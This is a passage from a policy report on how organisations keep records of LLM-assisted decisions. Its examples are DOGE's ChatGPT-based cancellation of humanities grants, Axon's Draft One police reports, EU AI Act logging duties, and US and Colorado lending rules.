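| Who signed and sent the notices? | Depositions of McDonald and Fox | The plaintiffs' lawyers asked |
| Did the White House press for speed? | Fox's message about "pressure from the top", and Cavanaugh's admission that there had been none | Fox wanted McDonald to hurry |

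The government maintained throughout that McDonald had made the final decision, and his name was on every notice. An auditor who had only the notices would have found an authorised official's signature in the right place. The email about who decided, together with the depositions, showed that McDonald had objected, that DOGE had overruled him, and that somebody else had typed his name.

This evidence appears to have changed the result. In July 2025, before discovery, McMahon gave the plaintiffs a temporary order because they were likely to win on their First Amendment claim. She did not think they had yet shown that DOGE had probably exceeded its authority. The record then contained none of the detail about DOGE's role or its use of ChatGPT. Ten months later, with that detail in the record, she ruled for them on the claim about DOGE's authority as well.

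The record was also incomplete. In a motion for sanctions, the plaintiffs alleged that McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used the messaging app Signal for official business and had not preserved the messages. McDonald testified that he had set his messages to delete automatically after "a matter of days". Cavanaugh had prepared weekly "deletions scorecards" of cancelled grants and shared them with DOGE's leaders over Signal. Any message explaining why the 40 or so surviving grants should be kept may well be gone.

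The reconstruction took a long time. The notices went out at the start of April 2025, the two main spreadsheets became public on 6 March 2026, and the ruling followed in May. The temporary order had stopped the government from giving the money to anyone else, but McMahon had not felt able to order the NEH to pay it to the original recipients.

### Who wrote the police report?

A police report is often the first account of an incident that a prosecutor reads, and officers may use it months later to refresh their memory before they testify. In 2024, the police technology company Axon launched Draft One, which writes first drafts of these reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and passes the transcript to an LLM, which at launch came from OpenAI. The LLM turns the transcript into a narrative with marked gaps for details the officer must supply. The officer then edits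 the text, confirms that it is accurate and submits it.

Because the LLM works from speech, its draft can contain errors that a tired officer might miss. Suppose an officer at a traffic stop asks, "Is that a knife?", and traffic drowns out the driver's reply that it is a comb. The final report contains the sentence "I saw a knife on the passenger seat." The LLM may have turned the question into an observation, or the officer may have added the sentence because he remembers a knife. A defence lawyer would cross-examine him quite differently in the two cases, and could quickly tell which one happened from the first draft, but not from the final report alone.

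The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that Axon's Draft One is designed to keep no log of which words came from the software and which from the officer. An Axon product manager has publicly defended this choice, saying that stored drafts would create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. More broadly, Axon argues that officers remain responsible for their reports because they must review and approve every one.

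The objection to keeping drafts has some merit, since police officers have always revised their reports and nobody expected them to hand over every abandoned sentence. But when an officer wrote both the draft and the final version, a lawyer could ask him about either. He can't explain why an LLM chose a particular word. The worry about disclosure is also a reason to keep drafts, since they would only burden a prosecutor if they contained something the defence might want to see.

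California's governor signed SB 524, a law on police reports written with AI, in October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Police must state on the report that they used AI to write all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that he or she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it used. The law also forbids vendors from selling or sharing the information that police give to the AI. California was the second state to pass such a law, after Utah.

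Each requirement would help the defence lawyer in the knife case in a different way. The disclosure would alert her that an LLM might have written the sentence, and the draft would show whether it had. The record of footage would lead her to the recording, where she could listen for the comb. The signature would let her hold the officer to his claim that he had checked. She still could not tell how carefully he had checked. If the draft and the final report are identical, he may have compared every line with his memory and found nothing to change, or he may have clicked through it in ten seconds.

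According to EFF, which campaigned for the bill and so is not neutral, California departments that used Draft One as it then stood had to persuade Axon to change the product, have officers save the drafts themselves, or stop using it. Relying on officers is the weakest option, because an officer who has let a serious error through would be responsible for preserving the proof of it.

EFF has published a guide to requesting public records about AI-written reports, because outsiders often can't tell whether a department uses such software. Anyone with access to the files can check compliance with SB 524 fairly easily. An auditor could take 50 reports that carry the disclosure and ask for the first draft, the user's name and the list of footage for each. It would be harder to find reports that should carry the disclosure but don't.

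### Old duties, fluent errors and many firms

Much of the demand for records comes from duties that are older than LLMs. US courts already required agencies to produce the material behind their decisions, and Congress had already specified when the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) could end a grant. Prosecutors already had to give the defence favourable evidence, and lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal. An organisation that uses an LLM in one of these processes still has the duty but may lose the means of meeting it, because reasoning that an employee would once have written down or remembered now happens in software that keeps no record of it. Some US states have also passed laws on automated decisions in general.

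Demands also grew because LLMs make errors in good prose, where they are easy to miss. A broken spreadsheet formula tends to produce an error code or an absurd number, which people notice. ChatGPT's rationale for the flap books was grammatical, confident and about the right project, so a reader would have had to compare it with the grant to see what was wrong. Such checks take up the time that people usually adopt an LLM to save. At five minutes per grant, checking 1,477 of them would take one person about 123 hours, or roughly three working weeks. Cavanaugh testified that the whole exercise had been "dragging out for two or three weeks" when he and Fox pushed McDonald to move faster.

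The surviving record matters more if people can't realistically catch each error at the time, because somebody has to be able to find it afterwards, along with others like it. The "DEI Rationale" column allowed the court to do this. After the plaintiffs saw one senseless rationale, they could read down the column for more.

LLMs also spread responsibility over more organisations. When an officer typed his own report, the defence had one author to question. With Draft One, Axon wrote the LLM's instructions, which the officer never sees, and decided what to store. Another company, which never sees the arrest, supplied the LLM. In hiring, the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* is suing the maker of screening software rather than the employers who turned him down. An outsider can often learn which of these organisations to question only from a record that connects what each one did.

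Responsibility was easier to assign in the grants case because DOGE used a general chatbot, wrote its own question and acted on the answers. McMahon could therefore attribute the whole process to the government without asking whether OpenAI shared the blame. This would have been harder if a contractor had sold the NEH a finished "grant review" product and the agency had not known that its hidden prompt included a question about DEI.

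### Did anyone need a rule about AI?

Critics of AI-specific legislation can cite the grants case. A federal judge relied on the Constitution and the statutes that govern the NEH to strike down one of the best-documented government misuses of an LLM. The excuse that the software was to blame failed at once. A special rule for AI might have missed part of the problem, since DOGE also used plain keyword searches and its staff made the final choices. On this view, legislators should leave the general law alone and let the courts apply it.

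The argument is right about the standard of legality, because existing law already barred the government from punishing disfavoured opinions. It is much weaker on evidence, because the plaintiffs depended heavily on luck. Fox could have put the descriptions to ChatGPT one at a time, noted only "cancel" or "keep", and deleted the chats. McDonald could have raised his objections by telephone. Either would have been an ordinary way to work and would have left the plaintiffs with far less to show the judge. Before discovery, they had not persuaded her that DOGE had probably exceeded its authority.

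The plaintiffs also had resources that most people lack. They included national scholarly associations and the Authors Guild, and their lawyers fought for documents for months. Someone refused a loan of a few thousand dollars, or a defendant whose lawyer has an hour to prepare, can't do the same. And a court can only order an organisation to hand over what it has. If a police department's software never stored the first draft, no lawyer could obtain it.

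The case supports a duty to keep records more strongly than it supports new rules on what an LLM may decide. But that duty can fail. The Federal Records Act already required officials to preserve, within 20 days, messages about government business sent through unofficial accounts, and the plaintiffs alleged that McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had not done so. The law relied on officials to save their own messages. Under SB 524, police departments could avoid this weakness if their software automatically saves the first draft before the officer reads it.

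## What does European law require?

The European Union (EU)'s AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require automatic records, technical documentation and human oversight when a lender uses an LLM to help decide on loan applications. The lender will also have to explain a refusal if the applicant asks. In July 2026, six days before these duties were due to start, the EU postponed them to December 2027. Until then, applicants must rely mainly on data-protection law, which the EU's highest court has strengthened in two recent judgments on credit scores.

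The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview from the EU's executive body, says the law is needed partly because people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage. This reason fits the loan case well.

### Is the loan product high-risk?

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category narrower than high-stakes uses. A system can qualify as part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices, or because its use appears in Annex III. That annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The use of ChatGPT to review humanities grants would probably have fallen outside the list, because the entry on public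 money concerns essential assistance benefits.

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Point 5(b) of the annex covers systems meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. The loan product reads a woman's bank statements and recommends whether to lend to her, so point 5(b) covers it.

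The draft would exclude a product from the high-risk category if it were sold solely for holiday loans, which the Commission does not regard as an essential service. It would also exclude a tool that only assesses companies, only sets prices or mainly looks for forged documents. If the software firm sold one product for both holiday loans and ordinary ones, the whole product would be high-risk.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions. The system must be meant to:

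- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by type;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The loan product meets none of them. Under the draft guidelines, a system that makes a specific recommendation about a case plays a decisive role in it, so its work is not merely preparatory. Labelling a transfer as a gambling debt probably also goes beyond a procedural task, because it involves judging data that matters to the decision.

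The product cannot use the exemption anyway, because it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and it is hard to see how an LLM could assess borrowers without profiling them.

The European Commission's draft also addresses two ways a company might try to avoid the rules. The software firm could not avoid them by requiring a loan officer to approve every refusal, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. It also could not avoid them by splitting the product into separate modules that read the statements, label transactions and write the recommendation. Under the draft, those modules count as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision.

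A provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Authorities should therefore be able to demand a written explanation from a provider that wrongly exempts its product.

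The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### When a lender becomes a provider

The lender may become a provider if it doesn't buy a loan product and its officers instead paste bank statements into a general-purpose chatbot, along with an instruction from head office to assess whether the applicant can repay.

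The European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the amended provision, lists three ways a company can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last expressly includes general-purpose systems. A lender that did any of these things would take on the provider's duties, including documentation and logging, for software it did not build.

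Whether the lender has changed the purpose depends partly on how the chatbot's developer describes its product. If the developer presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. The chatbot would then have been high-risk from the start, with its developer as the provider. A ban on credit decisions in the terms of service would not help the developer if its advertising showed a bank using the chatbot to make them.

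The 2026 amendment spells out that the original provider must give a company that takes over its role sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A consistent exclusion can therefore protect the developer from both sets of duties. The lender must still document the system, but this paragraph of the law gives it no right to information from the developer.

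Article 25(4) might fill the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and access the provider needs. The rule covers general-purpose models, even those released under an open-source licence. The amendment made breaches of these duties punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Still, a developer that has forbidden the use of its model for credit decisions has little reason to sign an agreement that helps a bank make them.

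The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. They could usefully cover what happens when a loan officer uses a chatbot in this way without the bank's permission.

### What records the duties would create

Under Article 11, the software firm must write technical documentation before it sells the product and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe the system's purpose, versions, design and data, and include dated test reports signed by the people responsible. A regulator could learn from it whether the firm ever tested the product on real bank statements. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Nobody outside the firm has to read the documentation before the product goes on sale, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can require assessment by an outside body.

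Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 then require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks must keep them with the records that financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer. Six months is short for a dispute, because an applicant who is refused in January and finds a lawyer in September could discover that the logs have already been deleted.

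The phrase "under their control" also leaves a gap, because the company that supplies the underlying LLM may hold the only complete copy of a request. If it supplies only the model, it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan product, so the retention rules in Articles 19 and 26 don't apply to it. The software firm would have to secure those records by contract or store its own copy.

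Article 14, on human oversight, mainly governs the product's design. The design must let the officer understand the product's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. It must also help the officer stay aware of the tendency to trust software too readily. Article 26 requires the lender to choose people with the competence, training and authority for the job. Neither article expressly requires a record of how an officer reviewed a particular application, and whether such reviews catch errors is an empirical question.

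Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess credit, as the lender does, or to price life and health insurance. The lender must describe how and how often it will use the product, whom the product could harm, how people will oversee it, and how the lender will handle complaints. It must notify the authority of the results. Since the amendment, it can reuse parts of the impact assessment that data-protection law may already require. The assessment might show that the lender foresaw misread transfers, but it would not cover this applicant's transfer.

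Article 86 contains the duty most directly relevant to an individual case. If a lender relies on an Annex III system for a decision that significantly harms someone, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 26 requires the lender to tell her that it uses such a system, so she should know to ask.

The right to an explanation doesn't include access to the log. A public body that enforces equality law can get documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises AI products. That authority can request them from the provider or the deployer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals separately with evidence in lawsuits over defective products.

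### What Article 12 leaves open

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to allow a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. They must record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after the system's sale, and monitoring of its operation by the deployer.

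All three concern how the system performs over time. None mentions a person who wants to contest a decision, so a log could serve its legal purposes and still be of little use to the applicant. Here is how one entry might look:

*14 March, 09:14. Request 5521. Model version 3.2. Input 6,200 tokens, output 180 tokens. No error. Recommendation: refuse. Officer 17: accepted.*

The software firm could use thousands of such entries to detect a sudden rise in refusals, which might signal trouble. But an auditor could not tell from this entry that the LLM had mistaken a transfer for a gambling debt. To show that, the entry would need to include the bank statements as the LLM received them, the text of the system prompt and the LLM's memo.

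Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't say whether prompts, retrieved documents, model versions or settings must be kept. A lender could argue that full traceability requires keeping the full text, since an LLM's output depends on every word it receives. It could also argue that copying complete bank statements into a log exposes customers to needless risk, and data-protection law does require organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. Logging a reference to a securely stored original would address both concerns, provided the original is kept as long as the log.

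The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Readers looking for a concrete checklist may apply this one too widely. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, presents much the same items as minimum requirements for all high-risk systems. The guide would require a lender to log a reference database even if it didn't use one, and the lender might follow the guide and still not log the prompt.

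*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Such logs typically contain inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors. They do not show whether people were confused about who was responsible for what, or whether anyone really exercised oversight, and many serious failures come from these problems.

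It is uncertain whether European law requires a lender to record whether a loan officer examined a system's output before clicking through. Legislators expressly required records to name the human reviewers for biometric systems but not for others, which suggests that they left the point open on purpose. On the other hand, a deployer can hardly monitor a system's operation without knowing how its staff respond to it. The lender would be wise to record the officer's review either way, because it may have to prove that its oversight was real.

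### The draft logging standards

Technical standards should supply some of the missing detail. Once the EU has formally recognised a European standard under the Act, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though authorities can still try to show otherwise.

Two draft standards deal with logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers how to log AI systems. The European one, prEN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and connects it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international text had just reached the final draft stage, the last before publication, and that the European text had reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on it.

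VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the draft standards as they stood in December 2025. ISO/IEC 24970 has three kinds of trigger for a log entry: routine operation, automated checks on performance or safety, and interventions by users or operators. An entry about an error should record its code, message, severity and context, and what the system did next, such as retrying, alerting a user or passing the problem to someone else. Entries can also contain times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities.

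Under the draft, organisations need durable storage and secure backups for the logs that law or regulation requires, and must decide who may read, write or delete them. They do not have to store every log forever. Outside auditors need permission to access the logs, and must be able to keep them secure and delete them when they are no longer needed. The European draft adds requirements on using risk management to choose which events to log, on logs for monitoring by providers and deployers, and on the contents of the instructions for use.

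This design makes sense for software that breaks, but the loan product returned no error code, so most of the error fields would be empty. The officer's click also might not count as an intervention, since he changed nothing.

| Item | Article 12 | Draft ISO/IEC 24970, as VDE summarises it | Use in the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of use | Minimum for remote biometrics only | Yes | Places the refusal before or after a change to the product |
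| Model version | Not named | Component identifiers | Identifies which LLM read the statements |
| Full prompt and documents | Not named | Not named | Shows what the LLM read |
| LLM's memo | Not named | Not named | Shows the gambling claim |
| Identity of the reviewer | Minimum for remote biometrics only | User identities, where privacy permits | Identifies the officer |
| Officer's review | Not named | Interventions trigger an entry | Might show an override; may miss a careless acceptance |

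VDE notes that the draft imposes no fixed format and offers a sample data structure that organisations can adapt. Based on this summary, a provider could add all the missing items or leave them out and still appear to follow the standard.

### The new dates and the systems already in use

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable as follows:

| Duties | Earlier date | Current date |
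|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III, such as the loan product | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

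Other transparency duties started on schedule. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, noted that from August banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. An applicant would then learn that she was talking to software, but not why the lender refused her.

The treatment of existing systems may matter more than the delay. The Act applies to a system put on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If the software firm sells its first copy in November 2027, it could sell the same unchanged product to a hundred more lenders in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private lender's system has no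 such deadline.

The exemption might not last long for a product built on an LLM. Developers retire old models, and replacing the LLM with a newer one looks like a significant change of design. It is less clear whether a rewritten system prompt would count, although one new sentence about unexplained transfers could alter many decisions. A firm that wanted to keep its exemption would have a reason to avoid improvements or describe them as minor.

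The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. The amendment does not address it, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's briefing, notes that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so an applicant who invoked the right today would probably lose. On a plain reading, the exemption for existing systems could also defeat her claim after December 2027 if the lender's product had not changed.

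### Did the delay repair anything?

The EU postponed the duties because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards and guidance were available. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Banks therefore have a date to plan for, but the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless legislators grant another delay.

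In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and concludes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time."

She is largely right about records. The amendment left Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 and 86 as they were, so a lender that didn't know in 2025 whether to log full prompts still doesn't know. But the amendment made some substantive changes. It lists what an original provider must hand over, which makes Article 25 easier to enforce, and it reduces paperwork for smaller firms. Her broader charge of overregulation is harder to judge from the loan case. The lender would face at least five sets of duties for one product, yet it could meet all of them and still have no record of the sentence that led to the refusal. This suggests that the rules are poorly aimed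 at least as much as it suggests that they are excessive.

European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society groups, opposed the wider package of changes as a rollback of people's protections. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society was urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act. The groups' objection is strongest for products launched during the delay. A bank can reasonably ask for sixteen more months to prepare, but that doesn't explain why a product launched in those months should stay exempt until its design changes.

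### What the applicant can use now

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of when the product went on sale. Article 15 entitles the applicant to a copy of the personal data that the lender holds about her, normally within a month. If the lender kept the LLM's memo, the claim in it about a gambling debt is personal data. She could read the claim and demand a correction under Article 16, which might be all she needs. But the GDPR also requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, so the lender may already have deleted the memo.

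Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may make a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

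The lender would answer that a loan officer made the decision. The Court of Justice weakened this defence in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave someone a low score, and a lender then refused them a loan. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights it gave to different facts, calling them a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the score didn't count as a decision, the agency could refuse to explain it, the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked, and the person would get no explanation from either.

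The case involved two companies, whereas the loan applicant's lender runs the product and makes the decision itself. The reasoning could still extend to her if the officer merely passes on what the LLM recommends. The best evidence for either side could be the lender's own log of how often officers disagree with the LLM. Overruling 3 in 1,000 recommendations to refuse would suggest that the LLM is effectively making the decisions, while overruling 200 in 1,000 would suggest that officers treat its output as advice. The Court set no threshold, however, and officers may also agree because the recommendations are good.

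The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This avoids the argument over the word "solely", because the right applies even when an officer signs the decision. The directive covers most ordinary consumer loans, and member states are required to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

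In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court described what an explanation under Article 15 must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

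For the loan applicant, such an explanation might read: "We treated your transfer of €800 as the repayment of a gambling debt. Had we treated it as a payment to a friend, we would have approved the loan." She could dispute that at once. But the lender must know that the second sentence is true, and an LLM's memo about its own reasoning doesn't establish that.

The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse a request simply by claiming a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The software firm might not want to submit its system prompt, but the prompt would show whether the firm had told the LLM to treat large unexplained transfers as gambling.

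## What do US law and US regulators require?

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions about people. An American lender that bought the loan product would be subject to a lending statute from the 1970s, oversight by bank regulators and a few state laws. In April 2026, bank regulators took LLMs out of their main guidance on models, and in May Colorado repealed the country's broadest AI law before it took effect. But Colorado's replacement still requires notices, human review and three years of records. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as new rules in California.

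### The reasons a lender owes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also entitled refused applicants to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

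The lender must give the reasons it actually used. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, such as excessive obligations in relation to income, and it warns lenders not to tick the closest item when the real reason isn't on the list. The list has no item for gambling, so if the lender refused the applicant because of the supposed gambling debt, the letter has to mention it.

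The stated reason must accurately describe what the lender relied on, but it doesn't have to be true. A letter that cites a gambling debt can satisfy the notice rule even if no such debt existed. The rule still helps the applicant, because she would spot the mistake at once and could send proof of what the transfer was for. A letter that cited "excessive obligations" would leave her guessing.

When a loan officer relies on an LLM, it can be unclear whose reasons the lender must give. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, if a scoring system refuses an applicant, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. If a person refuses the applicant, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. If the loan officer reviewed only the LLM's recommendation, the lender can't truthfully list things he would have found in the bank statements,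 so it has to find out what the LLM relied on. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific reasons. The duty to give those reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it would remain if the Bureau changed its position.

Regulation B also requires the lender, for 25 months after notifying a consumer, to keep the application, the notice and any written or recorded information it used to evaluate her. The LLM's memo seems to fit that description, since the officer acted on it. The rule doesn't mention system prompts or model versions, but it is more specific than Article 12 of the EU AI Act about what one person's file must contain. The applicant can also sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act without waiting for a regulator.

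### What bank supervisors expect of a model

Bank supervisors focus more on whether a bank's models work than on individual applicants. From April 2011 their main guide was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued jointly. It defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates.

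SR 11-7 asked banks to document each model well enough for a newcomer to understand how it worked and where it might fail. People independent of the model's developers had to validate it by checking whether its design made sense, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what later happened. The bank also had to keep an inventory of its models and have competent people who could criticise a model and get it changed. These requirements also applied to models bought from outside suppliers, even if the supplier kept the code secret.

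These methods work well for an ordinary credit score. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4 per cent chance of default, about 40 should default, and if 90 do, something is wrong. A memo that calls a transfer a gambling debt can't be checked this way. The bank would have to sample transfers, find out what each was for and count the LLM's mistakes. It was also debatable whether a recommendation written in words counted as a quantitative estimate.

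On 17 April 2026, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which includes LLMs, or agentic AI. The regulators promised a separate request for information on how banks use such systems.

A lender's old statistical scorecard is now subject to more detailed expectations than the LLM that might replace it. There is a reasonable argument for waiting, because rules designed for numerical forecasts could lead banks to run elaborate tests that miss the errors LLMs make. But banks are already using LLMs, and an internal auditor who wants a validation report for the loan product can no longer cite the most obvious document.

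SR 11-7 was guidance and never had the force of law, so leaving LLMs out of its successor doesn't legalize anything. Examiners can still ask whether a bank is operating safely, whether it manages its suppliers properly and whether its refusal letters comply with Regulation B. If the LLM only labelled transactions and the recommendation came from an ordinary credit score, the score would still be a model, and anyone validating it seriously would want to check the labels that went into it.

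### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205. It was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" systems used in areas such as lending, hiring, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*. The state postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced it with a law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that makes or guides decisions about people.

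The two laws compare as follows:

| Duty | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year | Dropped |
| Notice that the system is in use | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | Principal reasons, and how the system contributed | Within 30 days, the decision and the system's role; draft rules add principal reasons |
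| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | An appeal, where technically feasible | Review and reconsideration, where commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

Colorado's SB 26-189 is better seen as redefining the right to human review than as creating it, because the 2024 Act already offered an appeal with human review. Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, presents the right as entirely new. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* lists the detailed consumer disclosures, the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the requirements the state removed.

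The repealed duties would have applied before the lender refused anyone. To complete an impact assessment, the lender would have had to consider what could go wrong with the product, and it might have thought of misread transfers. It would also have had to look for differences between groups of applicants, which one refused applicant can't see from her own file. The law that remains mostly helps individuals after a refusal. Discrimination law still applies, and SB 26-189 expressly provides that using ADMT is no defence to a discrimination claim, much as Judge McMahon held in the humanities grants case.

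### The loan refusal under SB 26-189

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, would cover the loan product. It applies when the output of an automated decision-making technology (ADMT) "materially influences" a decision in one of seven areas, including lending. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by recommending or classifying.

The law doesn't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. This exemption could be difficult to apply to LLMs, because their summaries can include inferences about the applicant, and the exemption doesn't cover an inference that materially influences the decision. For example, "one transfer of $900 on 3 March" only summarises, while "one transfer of $900 to repay a gambling debt" includes an inference. A single phrase like that could bring a product under the law even if the supplier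 markets it as a summariser.

The lender must tell the applicant in advance that it uses the product, though a link near the application form would be enough. Within 30 days of refusing her, it must describe in plain language the decision and the product's role in it. It must also explain how she can find out the product's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of data it used. The law lets lenders combine this with the federal adverse-action notice, so she could receive a single letter.

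The applicant can then ask the lender to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the refusal. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. An officer who reread the LLM's memo without opening the bank statements would not meet these requirements.

Correction could be more contentious because the law exempts "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The lender might argue that "gambling debt" was the LLM's opinion of the transfer. The applicant has the better argument, because what a past payment was for is a matter of fact, but the statute doesn't explicitly settle the question.

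The retention rule requires deployers to keep whatever is reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, which "may include" version identifiers and change logs. The law doesn't mention prompts or the documents the model read, a gap similar to the one in Article 12 of the EU AI Act. However, the retention period is much longer than the EU's six-month minimum.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he takes action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in 2026–27 and assumed it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law applies for only half of that financial year, but the budget is still small for overseeing automated refusals of loans, jobs, homes and insurance across Colorado.

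### Colorado's unfinished rules

Much depends on rules that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, must adopt by 1 January. His office published a first draft on 11 August, issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

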